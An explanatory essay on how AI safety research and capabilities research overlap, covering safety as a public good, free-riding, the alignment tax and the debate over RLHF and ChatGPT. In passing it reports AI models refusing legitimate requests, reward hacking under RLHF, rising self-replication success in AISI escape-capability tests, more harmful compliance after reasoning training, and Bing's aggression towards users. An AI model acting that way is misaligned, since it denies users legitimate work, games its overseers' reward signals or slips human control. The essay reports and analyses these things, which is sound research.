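# How AI safety research and AI capabilities advance together, and what this means for safety as a public good

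## Safety research, capabilities research and public goods

AI safety research is meant to reduce the chance or harm of accidents, misuse or loss of control involving artificial intelligence. Capabilities research is meant to extend what AI systems can do. The two overlap because some work that makes a system safer also makes it more capable, more useful or easier to sell, and some safety work cannot begin until capable systems exist. Economists and policy researchers often describe AI safety as a public good, which markets tend to undersupply because everyone benefits from it. Whether that description is accurate depends partly on how large the overlap is and who gains from it.

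### What frontier developers do

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The term has no fixed technical threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no minimum for model size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology advances.

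The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages in building such a system. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train a model on this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model for particular uses by showing it good examples or rewarding desirable outputs. They then combine the result with other software, such as a chat interface and web access, release it, and continue to monitor and update it.

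Developers can add safety measures at almost all of these stages. They can filter harmful material out of the training data, reward harmless answers in post-training, add software that blocks dangerous requests, and watch for misuse after release. They also make the system more capable at the same stages, often with the same tools, which is one reason safety and capabilities work are hard to separate in practice.

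Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few organisations can spend that much, and those spending it expect to earn it back.

### Capabilities and safety research

Capabilities are what an AI system can do across tasks, whatever people use it for. One example of capabilities research is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer gives a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks, and rewards correct answers. Over many rounds, the model gets better at solving them. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in 2025 such systems from Google and OpenAI solved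 International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The purpose of this training is not safety, although safety researchers may later use the stronger model.

Filtering training data is a clear example of safety research. Researchers remove documents about dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, before pre-training begins so that the model never learns their contents. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering prevented models from acquiring this kind of knowledge. A filtered model can do slightly less than it otherwise could, and a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet gains nothing from the filtering.

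Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seems to be both safety research and capabilities research. People compare or rate a model's outputs, the developer turns their judgements into a reward signal, and further training makes the preferred kind of output more likely. Raters tend to prefer answers that do what the user asked, and they can mark down answers that are abusive or would help someone commit a crime. One round of training can therefore make a model more useful and less harmful. Bengio and colleagues list RLHF among the ways of improving a model's performance, and describe it in their glossary as a way to bring a model's behaviour closer to human values and intentions.

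Safety research is defined by its purpose, which is to reduce harm. Capabilities are a property of the resulting system, so work done for safety can also raise them.

### Who does safety research, and how much of it there is

AI developers, university groups, non-profits and government institutes do most AI safety research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists individual organisations and estimates the staff of each. It estimates that Anthropic has the equivalent of 40 full-time safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The university groups listed include the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (10). The non-profits include METR (31) and Apollo Research (19), which both test what AI models can do and how they behave.

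The largest single entry, with 50, is the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose research is an example of safety work outside a company. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tested models for abilities they would need to escape human control, such as copying themselves to other computers. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI found no evidence of models attempting self-replication spontaneously.

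The post estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These numbers are rough, because the author estimated staff from the organisations' websites. The technical list also includes one non-profit, Apart Research, twice. Even so, the total is probably too low. As a commenter pointed out and the author accepted, the method counts people at organisations known for AI safety and misses the many academics who work on it elsewhere.

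Counts of published papers give a better idea of proportion, but the answer depends on how safety is defined and what it is compared with. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers (34) in 2020 to 6.4% (1,282) in 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva had a language model classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, using a narrow definition of safety centred on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Silva chose this definition deliberately, arguing that it now governs the field and wrongly leaves out racial discrimination and other harms that AI already does to people.

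The individual labels are less certain than the trend. A second language model's labels matched the first's for 98% of papers when identifying those on safety or ethics. The match fell to 85% when classifying whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count, and much of that agreement could be due to chance. A human reviewer checked 34 of the disputed cases and agreed with the original model's label in 29.

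Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models; red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses; and alignment training, which trains a model to behave as people intend. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with scheming, control, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. Silva's method gave each paper one main focus, so a paper on a technique that improves both safety and performance is counted under only one heading. The 6.4% figure therefore does not measure how much of the safety research also advanced capabilities.

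Safety's share of AI research as a whole is smaller. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. It uses a very broad definition of safety and a much larger collection of English-language articles. Newer ETO figures give a rough estimate of a little under 3%. ETO's *AI safety* tables show that American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* equates nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine with roughly 10% of the field, which implies about 2 million AI articles in all.

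The share of research devoted to safety is higher at the institutions closest to the frontier. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them, about 12%, as work on safety or reliability. It found that the companies' research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release. Published papers leave out work that developers keep private, so none of these figures measures a company's total safety effort.

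### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut others out of its benefits. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses these two properties to separate four types of good. The table below lists the paper's international examples of each.

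| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network, an academic journal |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fish stocks in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

A barrel of oil has an owner, and once burned it is gone. An academic journal can have one more reader without leaving less for the rest, but its publisher can limit access to subscribers. Any boat can catch fish in the open ocean, but each catch leaves fewer for the others. A stable climate differs from all of these because a country benefits from it even if it did nothing to protect it, and that benefit takes nothing from other countries.

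Much of what safety research produces resembles a public good. Once researchers publish a way of filtering dangerous material out of training data, any developer can use it without leaving less for others. If the method lowers the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, people who never paid for the research are safer too. The fit is imperfect because the chips and specialist staff that the research needs are private goods, and a safety technique that a developer keeps secret is, for a time, more like a club good.

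Public goods are prone to free-riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. This can stop a worthwhile project. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and its results, once available, are worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together the five would gain $20 million, so as a group they should want the project to go ahead. But a developer that paid for the project alone would lose $6 million overall, while its four rivals would each gain $4 million without paying anything.

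| Who pays | Result for each payer | Result for each non-payer | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |
| One developer | −6 | +4 | +10 |
| Four developers, 2.5 each | +1.5 | +4 | +10 |
| All five, 2 each | +2 | – | +10 |

The total gain is 10 whenever the project goes ahead, but any developer that doesn't pay gains more than those that do. If all five split the cost equally, each gains 2, which is better than having no project. However, a developer that expects the other four to continue without it can gain 4 by dropping out. If every developer reasons this way, nobody pays and the gain of 10 is lost.

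The same problem arises with other numbers. With *n* developers, a benefit of *b* to each and a total cost of *c*, it occurs whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, because the project then costs more than it is worth to any one developer but less than it is worth to all of them together. If the project cost less than *b*, a single developer would pay for it out of self-interest, and if it cost more than *nb*, it would not be worth doing, at least for the developers' own sake.

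Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to under-provide AI safety for this reason. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, and governments and research institutions are also tempted to wait for someone else to act. The problem is probably worse in the real industry than in the example. The figure of 20 includes only the developers' gains, but many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. Bengio and colleagues cite people whose likenesses are used in sexual images without their consent. The cost may also be higher than 10, because a developer that delays a release for further testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival.

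But the example assumes that the developer who pays gets nothing from the project beyond the 4 that every other developer gets. A company that funds work on RLHF may end up with a safer model that is also a better product, and it can sell that improvement for its own benefit. Economists call an activity that yields both a shared and a private benefit a joint product. Blomquist and colleagues treat the link between safety and capabilities mainly as a difficulty, because sharing a safety advance may also spread capabilities with military or security risks. But the same link could be the reason a developer decides to spend the 10.

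## What it means for safety and capabilities to be entangled

Safety and capabilities are entangled when work that advances safety also advances capabilities, or depends on them. Entanglement covers at least five relations, and a piece of research can involve one without the others.

### Five relations

Sometimes one technique improves both safety and capabilities. RLHF is the usual example. Richard Ngo writes in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that it makes language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently.

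Capabilities researchers can also reuse findings from safety research. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check, often with help from other AI systems. Ngo cites a study in which AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Critics like these can catch a misbehaving model and also clean up the data for training a stronger one.

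Safety work can make a product fit to sell, and the sales can fund further development. Few people would buy a household robot that occasionally injures children. Once engineers fix the fault, the company can sell the robot and spend the revenue on a more capable successor, even if the fix gave the robot no new abilities.

Some safety work needs capable systems to study. AISI could measure rising success rates in its self-replication tests only because developers had already built models with some of the necessary abilities.

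Finally, greater capability can itself prevent accidents, even without any safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of an agent with a better internal model of the world, which may be less likely to cause unintended side effects.

The distinction matters when researchers claim that their work has no effect on capabilities. Tests may show that a method leaves a model's scores unchanged, which rules out a direct improvement, but not whether another team will reuse the idea or whether sales of the safer product will help pay for the next model.

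### Two senses of capability

"Capability" can mean either raw ability (the range of things a system can do) or usefulness to the principal (the person or organisation the system acts for). A coding assistant might be able to write any program that an expert could, but be of little use to its principal because it often ignores requests and writes something else. Training it to follow requests could make it far more useful without changing its raw ability.

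If capability means usefulness to the principal, alignment is a capability by definition. An aligned system tries to do what its principal wants, and of two systems with the same raw ability, the one that tries harder to do this will generally be more useful to the principal. Because this follows from the definitions, it doesn't show whether alignment research gives models new skills, such as designing a weapon or writing better AI software.

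Alignment research plausibly also increases raw ability in some cases, though this is an empirical question. A system that has to infer people's preferences from examples may need a detailed model of human psychology, which it could also use to manipulate people.

### Capabilities externalities and differential progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned mainly with raw ability, which they call general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A capabilities externality is an increase in these capabilities as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal.

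They argue that greater intelligence helps a model avoid mistakes but also makes it more effective when it acts destructively or when a malicious person directs it. They compare this with people, who can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. So if a method improves a safety score by making the model more intelligent, its effect on total risk is unclear. A method that improves the score without making the model more intelligent is easier to defend.

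Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to measure how a method affects both safety and general capabilities. The safety metric could be how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs, and the capabilities metric could be accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. They say researchers should then show that the method improves the balance between the two, or loosely, the safety-capabilities ratio. They want more cautious researchers to aim for no capabilities externality.

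The ratio is undefined when capabilities don't change, and its two scores are usually in different units. The requirement behind it is clearer. Safety should improve more than it would have by default as models become more capable. Suppose that among existing image models, each 10-point gain in accuracy comes with a 4-point gain in detecting unfamiliar images. Three new methods would then compare as follows.

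| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in detection | Gain in detection expected by default | Extra gain in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +10 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| New detector | 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Mixed method | +5 | +5 | +2 | +3 |

The larger model and the new detector have the same safety score, but only the detector improves on the trend. The mixed method improves the balance despite its capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika found a similar pattern in real ImageNet models, where detection tended to improve with accuracy, but some methods improved detection without substantially raising accuracy.

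Progress that improves safety more than capabilities is called differential safety progress. The idea goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which proposed "differential technological development". Bostrom thought people probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how quickly and in what order different technologies arrived. He recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom regarded advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them.

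The principle doesn't settle which technologies belong on which side. Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early because it could help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. He acknowledged that it had its own dangers but thought people would have to face them eventually. Someone who considers AI the greatest risk could apply the same principle and reach the opposite conclusion.

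Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, restate the idea for government funding and regulation. They add two practical conditions, which they conclude can sometimes be met: people must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and to change its timing. Entanglement makes the first condition harder to meet, because the same result can have effects of both kinds.

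### The alignment tax

Safety work can produce a capabilities externality, which is a gain in capabilities, and an alignment tax, which is what the developer gives up to do the work. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into lost performance, development costs such as computing and researchers' time, and delay before release. It uses the example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months, though by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three.

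Leike also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model needs two attempts to match one by the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a rival. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar point about adoption, and counts a technique's complexity as part of its tax, along with any loss of capabilities.

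The tax is negative when the safer system also performs better, but not every definition allows this. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a simple difference:

tax = performance before alignment − performance after alignment

If a model's performance score falls from 80 to 77 after alignment, its alignment tax is 3. If the score rises to 83, the tax is −3. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the tax to zero whenever performance rises, so its measure can't show a gain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes that safety training always reduces performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must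 reduce the other.

Sun and colleagues also show where the tax comes from during training. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps. Let *g*ₛ be the gradient for safety, which determines the direction of a step that improves safety, and *g*ᵣ the gradient for reasoning. If *η* is the size of the step, adding the safety step costs approximately

−*η*⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩

in reasoning performance. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two directions partly agree, zero when they are unrelated and negative when they conflict. Agreement therefore gives a negative tax, and conflict a positive one. Sun and colleagues' method removes the part of the safety step that conflicts with reasoning. They report that it made models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer without compromising general reasoning. The mathematical guarantee is narrower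 than this result, since it ignores the smaller effects that can build up over many steps.

Whether an alignment tax is negative also depends on which models are compared. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives RLHF as an early example of a negative tax, because leading developers adopted it for its commercial benefits as well as its effect on harmful outputs. One commenter objected that developers could use RLHF to reward only helpful answers, and would probably get a more capable model than if they also rewarded harmless ones.

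Suppose a base model scores 60 for usefulness. RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness raises the score to 80, while RLHF for helpfulness alone raises it to 84. The tax is −20 compared with the base model and +4 compared with the best alternative. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to use RLHF and a small one to leave out the harmlessness training. Another commenter added that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remained harder to build than dangerous advanced AI.

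### Whether the two kinds of research can be told apart

Ngo thinks that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems much better than they describe research, for three reasons. Research is hard to classify by its effects, because important discoveries often prove useful in unexpected areas. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they have different views of how AI could cause harm and how difficult alignment is. And much machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work, because it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalise.

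Ngo proposes a spectrum from alignment to capabilities research, based on how researchers approach a problem. Work is closer to the alignment end if it focuses on rare, worst-case failures and tries to explain what happens inside a model, and closer to the capabilities end if it focuses on average performance and on making things work. Making models larger is near the capabilities end, while agent foundations, which studies the theory of goal-directed agents, is near the alignment end. Ngo admits that exactly where each subfield falls is subjective.

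Even research at the alignment end of the spectrum may also advance capabilities. Ngo notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, kept its agent-foundations work secret because it thought the work might do so. A reviewer of Ngo's post accepted that much of the research on the spectrum is dual-use, but argued that shallow methods that work most of the time are often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough for alignment.

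Another option is to define research by its goals. A commenter on Ngo's post proposed defining alignment research as work whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned, arguing that researchers usually state their motives and that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects. Ngo replied that someone might study neural networks out of curiosity and produce valuable safety results, while someone else might train a frontier model to study its safety, which would count as alignment research under this definition. He also worried that funders would favour people who expressed the right beliefs.

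Defining safety research by its purpose works reasonably well for describing the field or counting the people in it, but it doesn't show whether a project reduced risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements avoid part of this dispute because they don't require classifying a project as safety or capabilities. A researcher can leave a method unlabeled and still report that it improved safety by more than the trend would predict. This is a good reply to the claim that projects can't be compared without a clear line between the two, but it addresses Ngo's concern about later uses less well, because tests on today's model can't measure what other researchers will do with the idea. People who disagree about the likely causes of harm may also choose different safety metrics and so get different balances between safety and capabilities.

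Many alignment researchers seem willing to accept some overlap between alignment and capabilities work. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers who had received grants. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals.

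### Hard cases

Truthfulness seems to be a safety goal, because false answers can harm people who rely on them. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Making a model more accurate increases its general capabilities. But a model can become more honest, in the sense of asserting only what it holds to be true, without learning any new facts. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration.

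Truthfulness scores can also rise while other abilities fall. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) strengthened the alignment of two small models and tested them on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 → 61.1 | 57.0 → 54.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.4 → 61.1 | 82.2 → 65.5 |

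Qwen and Llama ended with almost the same truthfulness score, but Qwen lost nearly 17 points in mathematics and Llama only about 2. The TruthfulQA score doesn't show whether the models became more honest or just learned more about misconceptions.

Calibration is easier to separate from raw ability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One that claims 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right is overconfident. If training lowers its stated confidence to 60%, it still gets 60 right, but users know better how far to trust it. This improves safety and usefulness with no change in accuracy. Ordinary post-training may make calibration worse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier studies in which calibration declined over successive stages of tuning, and treats this as part of the alignment tax. Since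 calibration matters for safety, some of that tax is a loss of safety.

A model that follows instructions is, almost by definition, more useful to the person giving them. Following instructions can reduce accidents, such as deleting a file the user said to keep, but it also helps people who give harmful instructions. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that training on users' preferences for particular tasks can amount to making a model more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest training on more lasting human values instead.

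Refusing dangerous requests makes a system less useful to the person asking, but it doesn't necessarily remove any ability. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the information. *EvalSafetyGap* describes evidence from selected models that some post-training changes refusals more readily than underlying knowledge, though this doesn't show that post-training always leaves knowledge and reasoning unaffected. Filtering training data instead aims to keep the model from learning the dangerous information.

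Making models more capable doesn't reliably make them refuse harmful requests either. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), researchers trained models further on logical-reasoning problems. The average rate of misaligned responses rose by about 10% on HarmBench, which tests harmful requests, and by about 11% on AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks for AI agents.

Whether a refusal makes a model less useful also depends on whose wishes count. A model that refuses weapons requests is more useful to a developer who wants it to refuse them, but less useful to the user who made the request. When a model refuses a legitimate request, neither the developer nor the user gets what they want, and Leike counts such refusals as a performance tax.

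## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main test case

Starting in 2017, researchers concerned about AI safety developed RLHF for modern AI systems, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. RLHF has therefore become the usual example in arguments about whether safety research does harm by speeding up AI development. Part of the disagreement is technical and concerns how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much a simpler kind of training could have achieved.

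### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 varied prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step involves no comparisons or rewards.

The second step was to collect comparisons. The model wrote between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single score. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

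loss = −log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₊ is the answer the contractor preferred, *y*₋ is the other answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer *y*₊. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is about 1.31. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The Elo system in chess similarly turns the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one will beat the other.

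In the third step, the model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to earn higher scores. Nobody had to read these answers, which is why a limited amount of human judgement could guide a large amount of training. But a reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model under enough pressure will find answers that score well for bad reasons, a problem known as reward hacking. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

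*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))

The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the current model, *π*, with how likely it was under the earlier one, *π*₀, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.2, a strange answer that scores 3.5 but is now 1,000 times as likely as before has a penalty of about 1.4, which leaves it with about 2.1. An ordinary answer that scores 3 and is twice as likely as before ends up with about 2.9, so training favours the ordinary one.

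### Why safety researchers developed it

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. A programmer who wants a robot to clean a table could reward it for some simple quantity that its sensors can measure, but the robot may then maximise that quantity without cleaning the table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They also wrote that overcoming the difficulty would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", so they could see from the start that the work would benefit capabilities. Their employers presented it as safety research: OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) introduced the method as a step towards safe AI, and DeepMind (2017) described the joint project as part of its technical safety work.

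In the experiments, people watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the clip they preferred. Between 15 minutes and five hours of this was enough to teach the program most of the tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, for which there was no obvious way to write a reward by hand. Using people's judgements directly as the reward would have required someone to watch for hundreds or thousands of hours.

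The basic approach was older. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to 2011, and describe their main contribution as making it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

Paul Christiano, the first author, writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he hoped the method would lead to more ambitious techniques that had long interested him. He names iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to handle tasks too hard for them alone, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke failures and train the model to avoid them. Like RLHF, these techniques train a model on expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought was impractical. He wanted RLHF to show that it could be done. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in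 mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then move beyond it to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A first attempt with small language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up, and a larger OpenAI team completed its first language-model project in 2019.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Contractors compared its answers with those of GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The largest InstructGPT did better still.

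| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT compared with | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples added to the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |

The test may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and found no significant change. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

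These results are about usefulness to the principal rather than raw ability. The small InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, even though it had the same design and far fewer parameters. There is no reason to think it knew more. RLHF also lowered the models' scores on several standard tests: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage; and translation from French to English.

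Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an alignment tax and worried that they would give people a reason to use unaligned models. They reduced the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. With this change, InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on DROP, a later version of SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the drift penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

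The RLHF run for the largest model also used only about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3 had. Leike's higher estimate covers the whole cost of developing InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at that time, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, a conclusion that a company with no interest in safety could also have reached.

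The safety gains were less even. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request. When the prompt asked for toxicity, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. During training, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and the resulting model usually followed harmful instructions too.

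### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI describes it as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation. He also co-authored the InstructGPT paper and had led the development of the reinforcement learning algorithm it used. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then.

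ChatGPT therefore descended directly from the 2017 research. But it also had a stronger underlying model than the original GPT-3, a conversational format, and a free public website. Any of these could account for part of its success.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence of RLHF research in January 2023, while this success was still new. He argues that the early work was worth doing, not that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and he relies on three premises.

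One argument is that RLHF was a necessary step. Christiano thinks that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, people judge a model's actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and developers train the model towards the actions people rate highly. RLHF is the basic version of this. Debate and similar methods give the judge more help, but they also need a reward learned from human judgement. Building the basic version also let researchers see how it fails, which they could previously only argue about, and taught them how to get such methods working in practice.

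Another premise is that other people would have adopted RLHF or a substitute anyway. Christiano writes that as RLHF became more valuable to companies, it became more certain that someone would develop it. In the comments below his post, he gives the example of Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thinks Schulman would have built RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work.

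The remaining premise is that RLHF had little effect on the speed of AI progress. According to Christiano, training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and developers could fix many obvious faults with cruder methods. He also expects safety research in general to have small side effects, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. In a separate exchange, he estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. In a footnote added later, he guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

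The InstructGPT results count somewhat against the claim about imitation. Raters preferred the RLHF model to one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone in 73% of comparisons, but this doesn't show how many fewer people would have used a chatbot built without RLHF.

The premise that RLHF was a necessary step also has a weakness, which Christiano himself raises in the comments. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well until models were larger. Safety researchers could have worked on something else while other people developed RLHF, which he considers the most convincing argument against the value of the early work.

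### The $10 billion objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. His best guess was that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of this was due to RLHF. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control than supervised training.

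Habryka also rejected the idea that others would have done the same work. A long time had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he said that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF except Anthropic, some of whose staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind was also using RLHF by 2023, but it had taken part in the original project, so it isn't an independent example either.

Christiano answered that most of ChatGPT's impact came from the conversational format, the easy access and the public not having noticed how far language models had advanced since GPT-3. People would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. The best available comparison was between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano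 considered the difference between them real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two.

A few weeks later, Habryka offered Microsoft's new Bing chatbot as further evidence. It had behaved aggressively towards users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. This is weak evidence, because the guess was unconfirmed and there were other possible causes. One commenter noted that Bing was also very repetitive, unlike earlier models without RLHF, and took this as a sign of poor training in general.

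Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than the $10 billion figure suggests. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting spending inside large technology companies. On that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano said he would probably accept. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, mainly because he thought a good part of the new money would go directly into building such systems and gave some weight to the possibility of a much more serious race between companies.

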